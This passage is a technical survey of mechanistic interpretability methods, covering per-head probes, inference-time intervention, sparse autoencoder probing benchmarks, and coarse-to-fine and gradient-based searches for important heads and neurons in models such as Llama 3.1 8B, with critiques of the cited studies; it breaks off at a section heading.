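A neuron's activation is a single number, but a head's activation is a vector, with 128 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The usual method trains a separate linear probe on each head's full vector and keeps the K heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data. The shortlist is sparse in that it omits most heads, but the method doesn't limit how many entries a probe may use within a head.

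A sparse probe inside a head would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, which is a good reason not to look for sparsity there. As with the residual stream, one can rotate a head's vector without changing the computation by adjusting the matrices before and after it. The head adds W_O a to the residual stream, where a is its vector and W_O is a learned matrix. For any rotation R, replacing a with Ra and W_O with W_O R⁻¹ leaves that contribution unchanged.

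A linear probe on a 128-entry head has 129 parameters, compared with two for a probe on one neuron, so it can fit more noise when examples are scarce. The method also scores each head separately, so it can fill the shortlist with duplicates, just as the mean-difference rule can with neurons.

### Inference-time intervention

The best-known use of per-head probes comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who wanted to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and several false answers. The procedure was as follows:

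1. Join each question to one of its answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run the model on each pair and record every head's vector at the last token.
2. For each of the 1,024 heads, fit a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to separate true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth.
3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K. The researchers settled on K = 48.
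4. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token. Here θ is a direction associated with truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength.

Many heads scored close to chance. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but a probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%, because false answers outnumber true ones by 4.1 to 3.2 per question. The best head reached 83.3%, and a single probe on all 1,024 heads together reached only 84.4%, so one head holds nearly all the information about truth that a linear probe could extract from the whole set. But many other heads may hold much of the same information, and the ranking doesn't measure what one head adds to another, so these results don't show that the best head is where the model represents truth.

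The researchers scored the edited model by multiplying the share of its answers that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model can always avoid falsehood by declining to comment. They tuned α separately for each version.

| What they shifted | Direction of the shift | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% |
| Selected heads | Random | 31.2% |
| Selected heads | Probe weights | 34.8% |
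| Selected heads | Difference between class means | 42.3% |
| All heads | Difference between class means | 35.4% |
| Single entries with the largest weights in the joint probe | Difference between class means | 39.2% |

Shifting whole heads worked better than shifting the same number of single entries from anywhere in the model, which fits the argument about rotation. The probe was more useful for choosing heads than for choosing a direction, because shifting along its weights gave a much smaller gain than shifting along a plain difference of means. But the comparison doesn't include randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear whether the ranking helped or whether shifting any small set of heads would have worked as well.

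The ranking also depends on the kind of probe. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. The change affected the first six layers most, and it made information about truth look much more spread out across heads.

Some signals may not yield a shortlist of heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports non-linear probes on all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat, for a signal related to calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). The best head explained 8.5% of the variance and the average head 2.2%. The top 526 heads accounted for 80% of the summed scores. If every head had scored the same, reaching 80% would have required 768 heads, so the signal is only mildly concentrated. However, summing the scores ignores overlap between heads, so a much smaller set might predict the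 signal equally well.

### Heads that predict and heads that have an effect

Two studies from 2026 compared probe accuracy with estimates of causal effect as ways to choose heads. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, asked models for short answers to maths problems and labelled each problem by whether the model got it right. For every head they took the direction θ from its average activation on failed problems to its average on solved ones. Most heads carried some information about success. To find the heads worth shifting, they scored each one by

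s = u · (σW_O θ), with u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

The term in brackets is what the head would add to the residual stream if the head were shifted by one standard deviation along θ. W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, and p₊ and p₋ are how often each token comes first in right and wrong answers, respectively. A head scores highly if shifting it would directly favour the tokens that tend to start right answers.

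Shifting the heads with the highest scores raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 16 points on average across three models. Shifting the heads with the most accurate probes, as in inference-time intervention, lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set, from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

These numbers make probe accuracy look worse than it should. The probe-based version also shifted heads along the probe's weights, the direction that Li and colleagues had already found to be inferior, so the drop reflects both the choice of heads and the choice of direction. Dutta and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found no reliable benefit when they chose heads at random. The choice of heads clearly matters, but it is less clear how much worse probe accuracy is for choosing them.

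The causal score measures only the direct path from a head to the output and leaves out what later layers do with the head's contribution, so it can be wrong about a head that works through other heads. It also depends heavily on a few opening tokens. Right answers mostly began with "To" (as in "To find the total..."), and the shifted models also began that way, then worked through the problem in a few lines. The selected heads may simply be the ones that make a model start an explanation. Finding them would help raise accuracy but would not show where the model does its reasoning.

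Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for other behaviours in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They built pairs of contrasting prompts and long responses, measured how strongly each head mediates the contrast, and altered the strongest mediators. In three models, altering these heads controlled refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing style better than altering heads chosen with probes. A third option is to learn the ranking, as in LoFiT. *REAL* (2025) describes how LoFiT trains a scaling factor for each head on examples of preferred behaviour and treats heads with large factors as the relevant ones.

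### A quota for each depth

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, wanted to measure how one head influences later ones and how that influence changes with the task. Their prompts describe a small graph by stating whether each of the edges A→B, B→C and A→C is present. The question is either whether the path A→B→C is complete or whether the direct edge A→C exists. They needed heads at several depths, and in four of their five models they chose them like this:

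1. Divide the layers into three depth ranges.
2. Score each head by how far apart its activations are on prompts with the answer True and prompts with the answer False, relative to their spread. Fit the direction on three groups of prompts, measure the separation on a fourth group with different node names, and rotate the groups.
3. Keep the four best heads in each range, 12 in total.
4. Form trios with one head from each range. For each trio, remove the part of the heads' output that lies along the True–False direction. The damage D is how much more this hurts the correct answer than random changes of the same size do.
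5. Compute what each head adds to the damage, D(trio) − D(trio without that head). Among trios in which at least two heads contribute consistently, choose the one whose second-strongest contributor adds the most.

The quota guarantees that every depth range has candidates. Suppose the 30 heads with the best separation are all in the last third of the model, perhaps because the model has computed an answer by then and many heads carry it. A plain top 12 would contain only late heads, and a researcher would learn nothing about how the model computed the answer. With the quota, the researcher also runs causal tests on four early and four middle heads.

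But the quota also selects early and middle heads when no head in those ranges is relevant. An early head can make the list just by ranking above other irrelevant early heads, and step 5 can keep it because only two of the three heads need to contribute. Finding heads from all three ranges in the final trio is therefore not evidence of how the computation is distributed across layers.

The selected heads are somewhat concerning because the early head is in the first or second layer in all four models. Llama's is in the first, where a head can do little more than average information about individual tokens. It might separate True from False by how often the word "present" occurs, because across the eight possible graphs, those with a complete path have 2.5 edges on average and the others about 1.2.

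This limits what one can conclude about the heads themselves, but it doesn't undermine the study's main comparison, which holds the heads fixed and changes the task. In one experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early layer so that the model answered a different question from the one in the prompt. Restoring the middle or the late head to its original output reversed only about 0.6% to 1.6% of the resulting change in the answer scores. They also computed their confidence intervals with the selected heads fixed, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that other prompts would have led to other heads.

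### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sets out, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The vector z is usually much longer than x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

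Researchers hope that each latent represents one feature, even when features are in superposition. For example, a single latent might detect "social security", which three polysemantic neurons detect together. However, latents belong to the autoencoder, which the model doesn't need in order to run. To test a latent's effect, a researcher has to change the model's activations along the latent's direction.

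Sparse autoencoders don't reduce the number of candidates either. The largest ones in the experiments below have about a million latents for a single layer, more than twice the number of neurons in all of Llama 3.1 8B.

K-sparse probing works the same way on latents as on neurons, usually with the mean-difference rule to select the latents. With k = 1, the probe tests whether any single latent detects the concept.

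### Sparse probing as a quality score

*SAEBench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing autoencoders. It reverses this procedure by using known concepts, such as a text's language or a person's profession, to judge the units, rather than using trusted units to find a concept. An autoencoder gets a high score if a probe on very few latents classifies the concepts accurately.

Chanin tested how reliable the probing score is. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how closely their latents matched the true features. For single features that the autoencoders should have learned, the rank correlation between this match and the probing score was 0.70 when the probe used one latent and 0.76 when it used four. The correlation fell to 0.49 with 16 latents, where nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% and the scores barely differed.

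Random variation in the evaluation is a problem on a real model. With the original score, which uses five datasets, two autoencoders evaluated once each at k = 1 must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. A later version with 113 datasets reduces this to 0.4 points. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoder designs from three random starting points each, a different design scored highest on the original k = 1 score for each starting point.

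A high-scoring latent can still fail to activate on some examples of its feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a test for feature absorption, in which other latents activate in place of the main one. The test uses sparse probing to find the main latent for a word's first letter, then looks for latents that replace it on particular words. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes already covers that information. A researcher who shortlists only the main latent would miss part of the feature.

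### Do latents improve on ordinary probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents help with the practical task of predicting labels from activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline made the front page. They ran most of their experiments on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using activations at the last token of each prompt, and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared probes that used 16 or 128 autoencoder latents with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

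A researcher who tries many probes and reports the best test score will find some datasets where the new method wins. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset using validation data and only then measured it on test data. They did this once with the ordinary methods alone and once with the autoencoder probes added, to see whether the addition raised the test score.

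With up to 1,024 training examples, the autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. This isn't very surprising, because a better set of units adds little when data is plentiful. But the probes didn't help on average even with as few as two training examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other. Logistic regression also did better than the probes in direct comparisons when some training labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

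A latent that looks like a near-perfect candidate for a concept on English data can be too narrow to detect it in other languages. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations. It was more active on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations, and it was inactive on the French one.

In another case, a latent scored 0.82 at distinguishing ChatGPT text from human text, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT samples were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human samples in a space. The latent made this flaw in the dataset easy to see, though the researchers later also found it by checking where an ordinary logistic regression gave its highest scores.

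How often the autoencoder probes won depended heavily on the baseline. They beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods also had a good way to combine tokens. An earlier report of a small advantage for autoencoder probes used a weaker way of combining tokens for its baseline and covered only one dataset.

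This contest is only partly relevant to drawing up a shortlist. An ordinary probe on the residual stream produces a single direction, so it can be more accurate without identifying any candidate components. Comparing latents with neurons as units for a sparse probe would be more relevant, but the contest didn't include that comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues do cite a study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which latents did worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information.

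### When a different unit helps

Models have few enough attention heads that researchers often don't need a probe to narrow the candidates and save compute. With 500 prompts, altering each of Llama 3.1 8B's heads in turn takes 512,000 runs, while doing the same for its neurons takes about 229 million. A researcher who has enough compute for the head runs should rank heads by measured effect. Probe accuracy is more useful for detecting a behaviour, or for adding heads that a causal ranking might miss because other heads can compensate when they are altered.

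Probing a head does not identify which part of its vector matters, because one head can carry several features. In inference-time intervention, the gain depended on both the heads chosen and the direction in which their activations were shifted, so the useful candidate there is a head together with a direction.

Latents should give better candidates when a feature is spread over polysemantic neurons and the autoencoder has learned it as a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found one promising case in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many wrongly labelled as grammatical. On examples where a panel of three language models disagreed with the original label, this latent was more accurate than logistic regression or a probe on 128 latents, even though the researchers had trained all three on the flawed labels.

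The autoencoder can also introduce ambiguity. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two autoencoders with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, share only about 30% of their features. He also cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on sparse probing. A latent may therefore separate the classes because of a particular training run, or because there are so many directions to choose from. Before interpreting a latent, it is reasonable to train a second autoencoder and look for the same latent, and to translate the prompts.

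## Searching from layers down to heads and neurons

A researcher who has too few runs to alter every component individually can alter whole groups first. If switching off all the heads in a layer changes nothing, it seems reasonable to skip that layer and use the remaining runs elsewhere. This method can find an important component in very few runs, but the result depends on how the researcher groups the components and how those within a group interact.

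### The search as a tree

One can picture a coarse-to-fine search as a tree. The root is the whole set of components, the first branches might be the layers, and the leaves are single heads or neurons. The researcher has to choose:

- a score for each group, usually how much the model's performance falls when the researcher ablates or patches everything in the group at once
- a keep rule, which determines which groups to open, such as the eight with the highest scores or all those above a threshold
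- a stopping rule, such as reaching single heads or running out of compute.

Hierarchical search can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. The table below gives the counts for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. One evaluation means scoring one group on the full set of prompts.

| Search | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Every head singly | 1,024 |
| All 32 layers, then every head in the best 8 | 32 + 256 = 288 |
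| All 32 layers, then every head in the best one | 32 + 32 = 64 |
| Repeated halving, testing both halves | 2 × 10 = 20 |

Repeated halving splits the 1,024 heads into two groups of 512, tests both, keeps the group with the larger effect and splits it again. After ten rounds, one head remains.

The figure of 20 evaluations applies only when there is one important head. If there are 32, scattered so that they share as few groups as possible, the search has to follow many branches and needs 382 evaluations. With 128 important heads it needs 1,022, about as many as testing every head. Coarse-to-fine search therefore saves compute only if the important components are few or close together in the tree.

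### Search-K-MSHC

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) used a layer-first search called Search-K-MSHC to find the heads that Google's Gemma-9B needs for three tasks: telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, checking sums, and checking the answers to short word problems.

Its target is a set of heads, a "minimum sufficient head circuit". With the whole set switched off, the model should do badly. Switching any K of its heads back on should lift the score S to at least

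U = S(baseline) + ε × (S(full model) − S(baseline))

where the baseline is a version of the model with some heads switched off. Chowdhary and colleagues set K to 10 and ε to 0.25, so ten heads need to recover only a quarter of the loss. The printed definition lists the first condition as a property of the set and doesn't impose it. It needs to, because a set of exactly ten heads has only one subset of ten, and switching that subset back on restores the full model. Any ten heads would qualify.

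The search has a layer stage and a head stage:

1. Switch off all the heads in a window of five neighbouring layers and measure how far the score falls. Move the window along by one layer and repeat.
2. Keep the quarter of the layers with the largest falls. Their heads are the candidates, and the model without them is the baseline.
3. Draw ten random subsets, each containing half of the candidates. Add each subset to the baseline in turn and find the one with the lowest score.
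4. If that score is below the threshold, discard every head in the subset. Otherwise halve the subset size, though never below ten.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the current subset size, and stop when even the worst of ten subsets of ten heads reaches the threshold.

On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the layer stage would take 28 evaluations and leave 256 heads. Each round of the head stage would take ten more evaluations.

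The head stage discards heads in bulk, which works badly if a task depends on a combination of heads. Suppose the model can do a task only when heads X and Y are both on, and both are among 256 candidates. A random half contains both only about a quarter of the time, so the worst of the ten subsets will almost certainly lack at least one of them. About two times in three it contains exactly one, and the search discards that head for good. The model can't do the task with the remaining 128 heads either. In the printed version, those heads form the only possible subset in the next round, so the search discards them as well.

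Chowdhary and colleagues offer a guarantee, but it assumes that whether a subset fails depends only on how many low-impact heads it has, so it doesn't cover heads that work only in particular combinations. Suppose that a share δ of the candidates are low-impact heads, and that a subset of K heads always fails if more than a share δ_T of it is low-impact. Then the chance that N random draws all miss such a subset is at most exp(−2NK(δ − δ_T)²). With ten draws of ten heads, this bound is about 14% if δ exceeds δ_T by 0.1, and practically zero if it exceeds δ_T by 0.3.

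The formula printed for the layer stage can't be the one they meant. It starts each layer's recorded fall at 0 and, after each window, replaces it with the minimum of the recorded value and the new measurement. If switching off a window lowers the score by 0.2, the minimum of 0 and 0.2 is 0, so a positive fall never registers. They probably meant to start from infinity, so that each layer ends up with the smallest fall among the windows that contain it. That would be a sensible rule. If only layer 10 matters, every window containing layer 10 causes a fall, but layer 11 also belongs to the window from 11 to 15, which causes none. Only layer 10 keeps a high value. (They could also have meant a maximum, but that would give layers 6 to 14 the same value.)

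Even the corrected rule favours the ends of the network, where layers belong to fewer windows. The first layer is in only one window, so the rule assigns it that window's whole fall even if the third layer caused it. The first four layers (0 to 3) each belong to fewer than five windows, and they are the same shallow layers where Chowdhary and colleagues found concentrated activity for word problems. This may be a coincidence, since the last four layers have the same advantage and Chowdhary and colleagues report no such concentration there.

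### A probe as the score

The score in Search-K-MSHC is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. Chowdhary and colleagues train it on the final layer's activations at each example's last token, reduced to at most five dimensions along which the examples vary most. The search therefore finds heads whose removal makes the label harder to decode from the last layer, though the model's own answer may depend on other information.

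The printed formulas use the same examples to fit the classifier and measure its accuracy, and Chowdhary and colleagues don't mention a train-test split. Using only five dimensions limits overfitting but doesn't remove it. They ran each trial on batches of 50 examples. A linear classifier with five inputs, fitted to 50 or 100 random points with random labels, would typically classify about 60% of those points correctly.

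| Task | Full model | Without the critical quarter of layers | Threshold for "sufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The first two columns of scores are medians from the paper, and the thresholds follow from them. Two of the three thresholds are about what fitting noise would give, but the scores without the critical layers are close to 0.50, which suggests that overfitting was small in practice. This is possibly because the examples come in pairs that differ by a single word or number, so the two members of a pair have similar activations and opposite labels. A more serious limitation is that ten heads count as sufficient for grammar at 59% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. There is also no comparison with switching off a random quarter of the layers.

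Over 20 trials, the search mostly selected heads in layers 0 to 6 for grammar. It selected heads in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20 for word problems, and throughout the network for sums. A few heads appeared in almost every trial for grammar and for sums, and these "super-heads" rarely overlapped between tasks. Chowdhary and colleagues argue that sums and grammar share mostly weak heads, while sums and word problems share stronger ones. The evidence for this is thin, because the Jaccard overlap among the more frequently selected heads was about 10% for sums and word problems and about 9% for sums and grammar.

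### Random blocks and gradient estimates

A search can group heads in any way, though layers are a natural choice. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared several ways of finding the components with the largest patching effects in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted each neuron at each token position as a separate component, so Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

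Two of Kramár and colleagues' methods search from coarse to fine. The Blocks method randomly assigns components to blocks of a fixed size, patches each block as a whole, and then tests the members of each block individually, starting with the block that had the largest effect. Smaller blocks leave fewer irrelevant components to test in each promising block but increase the number of blocks to test. For one important head among 1,024, the best block size is 32, which takes at most 64 evaluations. The Hierarchical method avoids this trade-off by nesting blocks inside larger blocks. If each block has B parts and only one of n components matters, finding it takes about B × log_B(n) evaluations. The whole number that minimizes this is B = 3, so they used three, though for 1,024 heads it saves only about one evaluation compared with halving.

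Search methods can be compared by their "cost of verified recall", the total number of runs needed to find and measure the K components with the largest true effects. A method first estimates the effect of every component, and the researcher then measures the true effects one at a time, starting with the largest estimate. Suppose the estimates take 100 runs, and the three components that matter most come first, third and sixth in the estimated order. The total for K = 3 is then 106 runs, compared with 3 if the researcher had known the right components beforehand. Each false alarm adds only one run, but a missed component can add many because it may not turn up until near the end of the list. This weighting is right for drawing up a shortlist, where missing an important component matters more than including an unimportant one.

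Attribution patching, which uses gradients, was much cheaper than both grouping methods and the other alternatives. It estimates the effect of patching a component as

(activation on the altered prompt − activation on the normal prompt) · gradient

where the gradient measures how quickly the model's loss changes as the component's activation on the normal prompt changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every component at once, so there is no need for groups. The method worked nearly as well on a pair of unrelated text fragments as on carefully matched prompts.

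An estimate like this assumes that the effect grows linearly, which is a poor assumption for attention. Suppose a head places 99% of its attention on one token, and patching lowers that token's pre-softmax score by 6. The attention falls to about 20%, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 6 percentage points because the slope at 99% is so shallow. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

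The second failure occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in either can then make the estimate far too small. To fix this, the researchers repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution to the gradient blocked, do this for each layer in turn, and average the sizes of the results. Blocking a layer that carries one of the two effects leaves the other in the estimate. The corrections helped find components that plain attribution patching had missed. The researchers also suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components to estimate how large the effects of any still missed could be.

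These results concern small components. Patching a whole layer is a bigger change, so a linear approximation may be less accurate. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching for layers if there is enough compute, and suggest Blocks for a single pair of prompts if there isn't. By 2024, then, gradient-based approximation had already removed much of the reason to search through groups when looking for heads and neurons.

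### When a group hides what is inside it

Every search through groups assumes that a group containing an important component will itself look important. Here, the effect of a head or layer is how far the model's score falls when a researcher switches it off, so a negative effect means the score rises. The assumption holds in the first row below and fails in different ways in the others.

| Contents of the layer | Heads tested singly | Layer tested whole |
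|---|---|---|
| One head that matters | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two heads with opposite effects | 0.30 and −0.28 | 0.02 |
| 32 heads that each matter slightly | 0.01 each | 0.32 |
| Two heads that can replace each other | 0 and 0 | 0.40 |
| One of two such heads, with the other in a different layer | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the heads' effects cancel, so the layer would rank below one whose only active head has an effect of 0.05. A search that examines heads only in the top-ranked layers could therefore discard the two most influential heads in the model. Taking the absolute value of the layer's effect doesn't help, because the heads' effects have already cancelled. Gradient methods can avoid this problem because they estimate an effect for each head, so the search can rank layers by the sum of the absolute estimates.

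The third row shows the opposite mistake. The layer looks slightly more important than the one with a single strong head, but searching inside it takes 32 evaluations and yields nothing worth shortlisting.

When two heads can replace each other, searching layers first may work better than testing heads one at a time. If both heads are in the same layer, the search finds that the layer matters but finds no important head inside it. A researcher who reports only single heads would then report nothing, so it is better to report the smallest group that passed the test. If the heads are in different layers, each layer test shows no effect because the other head still works. Testing all 1,024 heads one at a time would miss them too.

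The last case is probably more common for heads that actively compensate. Heads in the same layer work in parallel from the same input, so when a researcher switches one off, only later layers can respond. Two heads in one layer can still be redundant, for instance if they write the same information and later layers need only one copy. But in the experiment mentioned earlier, the compensation that made up about 70% of the loss from ablating a head had to come from later layers. At that rate, a head that contributes 0.40 would have a measured effect of 0.12. Kramár and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on this kind of self-repair and acknowledge that their own measure, the total effect of patching, gives such components too little weight.

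Grouping neighbouring layers is therefore a reasonable precaution. The five-layer windows in Search-K-MSHC would include both a head and a backup up to four layers later, although the method's head stage could still discard one of them. Random blocks would rarely do this, because two particular heads out of 1,024 land in the same block of 32 only about 3% of the time. Denoising can also help because it finds both of two interchangeable heads, but it misses heads that work only together.

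Averaging over prompts can hide a component, much as averaging over a layer can. A neuron may raise the right answer's score on some prompts and lower it on others. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often, so they averaged the absolute values of the effects. They also found components that mattered for only one particular name in the prompts, and these can have a small average effect with or without signs.

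### Checking a window of layers

Researchers often limit a search to a range of layers that looks promising. They can check this choice by widening the range and seeing whether the search still selects components from the same part of the model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for one of the three models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*.

Their prompts list ten tokens. In some runs they add a vector that represents a concept, such as a particular word, to the model's hidden state at one of the ten positions, without changing the text. The model has to name the position or answer "none". They wanted to find what they call gate heads, the heads that determine whether the model reports any position.

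They chose a window of layers for each model by observing the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The window begins where runs that end in a position start to separate from runs that end in "none", and it ends just before the layer where different positions become easy to tell apart. This gave layers 17 to 23 for Qwen3-4B, 13 to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 28 for Gemma 3 12B. They then intervened on the heads inside each window, training a mask to pick the best 32.

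For the check, they searched layers 12 to 27 of Gemma. Layers 12 to 20, which they had not searched before, held 56% of the heads, so a random selection of 32 heads would have included about 18 from those layers. The search selected five from them when looking for heads that switch reports on, and two when looking for heads that switch reports off. The rest of the selected heads were in layers 21 to 27.

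This is good evidence that the window for Gemma didn't start too late. It is weaker evidence about where the window should end, because the wider search added no later layers and left out layer 28. It also doesn't extend to Qwen or Llama, whose windows are narrower (Llama's covers only an eighth of the model). In every model, Zou and colleagues found that the selected heads had much larger effects than random ones, but they drew the random heads from inside the window. That comparison supports the choice of heads within the window but can't reveal important heads outside it.

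In the same study, Zou and colleagues did not need a window to find the heads that determine which position the model names. They patched every head in the model one at a time. Most had almost no effect, and the largest effects came from one or two heads in a single layer, such as head 24 in layer 17 of Llama. Testing heads individually therefore worked very well.

Testing heads one at a time might not have found the gate heads. The researchers tried sets of 1 to 64 heads, and the sets chosen by the mask began to have a clearly larger effect than random sets only somewhere between 16 and 32 heads. If even the best 16 heads together do little more than 16 random ones, the effect of any single gate head is probably too small to notice. Researchers who tested each head separately would then conclude that the model has heads for choosing a position but none for deciding whether to report one.

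### Starting from heads or starting from neurons

A search can also move from large components to small ones by following connections, first finding the important heads and then looking for the neurons that supply them with information. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a direct search over neurons.

They studied pairs of models with the same architecture, one that had only been through general training and one that its developers had also trained to follow instructions. The tasks were simple instructions, such as writing everything in capital letters or using no commas. Weight patching copies one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model and measures how much closer this brings the base model to its counterpart:

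E(c) = (F(base with c copied) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

Here F measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer points in a direction associated with the instruction. A value of 1 would mean that copying this one component closed the whole gap. Sun and colleagues also ran the corresponding test with activations, copying a component's output from one model to the other while both processed the same prompt.

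Copying activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers. For the instruction to use capitals, ablating a few of the top heads did serious damage, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered much less than restoring the early neurons. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and pass on a signal that the neurons produce. A layer-first search with activations would therefore probably have searched within the middle layers and never tested the early neurons.

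Following connections backwards might avoid this. For each of the top 20 heads, the researchers calculated which change in the head's input would most increase F. They then ranked earlier neurons by how strongly the difference between the two models' weights pushes the input in that direction. Finally, they compared this ranking with the neurons that weight patching had found directly.

| Model | Best of the 20 heads | Average of top 5 heads | Average of all 20 |
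|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The numbers are overlaps between the two lists, averaged over six instructions. Short random lists would overlap far less, since these models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. But even the best head leads to only a little over half of the neurons in the direct list, and a typical head among the 20 leads to about a third. The overlap also varies by instruction. In the 3B model, the best head's overlap was 0.78 for capitals and 0.41 for dividing a text into sections. Pooling the lists from several heads might recover more neurons, but it would make the shortlist longer.

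The two routes are also not fully independent. Both use the same measure F and the same differences between the two models' weights, and both rely on gradients to rank large numbers of neurons. Some of the overlap between their lists could therefore come from shared errors.

Sun and colleagues measured those errors by testing every component exactly and comparing the results with a gradient estimate. For heads, the top 20 from the two methods overlapped by 66% to 68%. For neurons, the overlap of the top 1,000 fell from 80% in the 3B model to 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. The estimate always took seconds. The exact test of all neurons took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, so few researchers will be able to check a neuron ranking this way. The exact test of all heads took between 6 and 52 minutes, short enough to make a coarse step unnecessary.

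Sun and colleagues also found that the early neurons act collectively. Ablating a fairly small set could make performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. This is another reason to distrust a search that stops because no single component passes. One way to address this is to score different combinations of many components.

### Starting from positions in the prompt

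A search can also start with coarse units that are not parts of the network. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) started with positions in the prompt and then looked for heads. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with a country whose capital the model has to supply.

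In one study, researchers first drew a graph in which each input, each output and each separator between them is a node, and an arrow shows information flowing from one position to another. To remove an arrow from A to B, they replaced what B can read from A, in every layer and head, with what it would have read in a prompt of random words. This coarse graph has few enough arrows for researchers to test plausible groups of them by hand.

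The simplest hypothesis was that each example's output position collects information from its own input, and the last position of the prompt then combines the examples. With only these connections, Gemma 2 2B kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capitals and on capitalising words. Adding connections between examples, usually from each one to the next, brought all five tasks to at least 90% with ten examples.

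Bakalova and colleagues then used gradients to find which heads carry each arrow. The heads that pass information between examples were mostly in the lower half of the network, and most of those that combine the examples were in the middle and upper layers. The researchers consider the restriction to a few positions key to making the result interpretable. The restriction also makes the result easier to transfer between models, because the positions in the prompt stay the same even though head numbers in a 2B model don't correspond to those in a 27B model. With ten examples, the graphs chosen for the 2B model also preserved at least 90% of the accuracy of the 9B and 27B models.

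The search for heads misses anything omitted from the graph of positions. Bakalova and colleagues removed the arrows to and from most separators early on because this barely affected accuracy. They later tried a harder version of a task in which the model turns present-tense verbs into the past tense. Seven of the ten examples were verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same as the present, so those examples fitted copying just as well. The full model was right 95% of the time. Removing the separator arrows lowered this to 85%, and a graph with only the original arrows plus arrows from each example to the next reached 68%. A wider graph that included separators reached 90%.

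If the researchers had tested only the easy prompts, they would have excluded the separators, and no later search for heads could have recovered them. Rerunning the coarse step on harder prompts before discarding a group is therefore a useful check, and it takes little compute because there are few groups to test.

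## Scoring many components together

A layer-first search drops most of the model after a few dozen measurements and never returns to it. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every component in the search until the end. One approach is to switch off random combinations of heads, then work out which heads explain the results. Another is to attach an adjustable mask to every component and train all the masks at once.

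### Ablating heads in random sets

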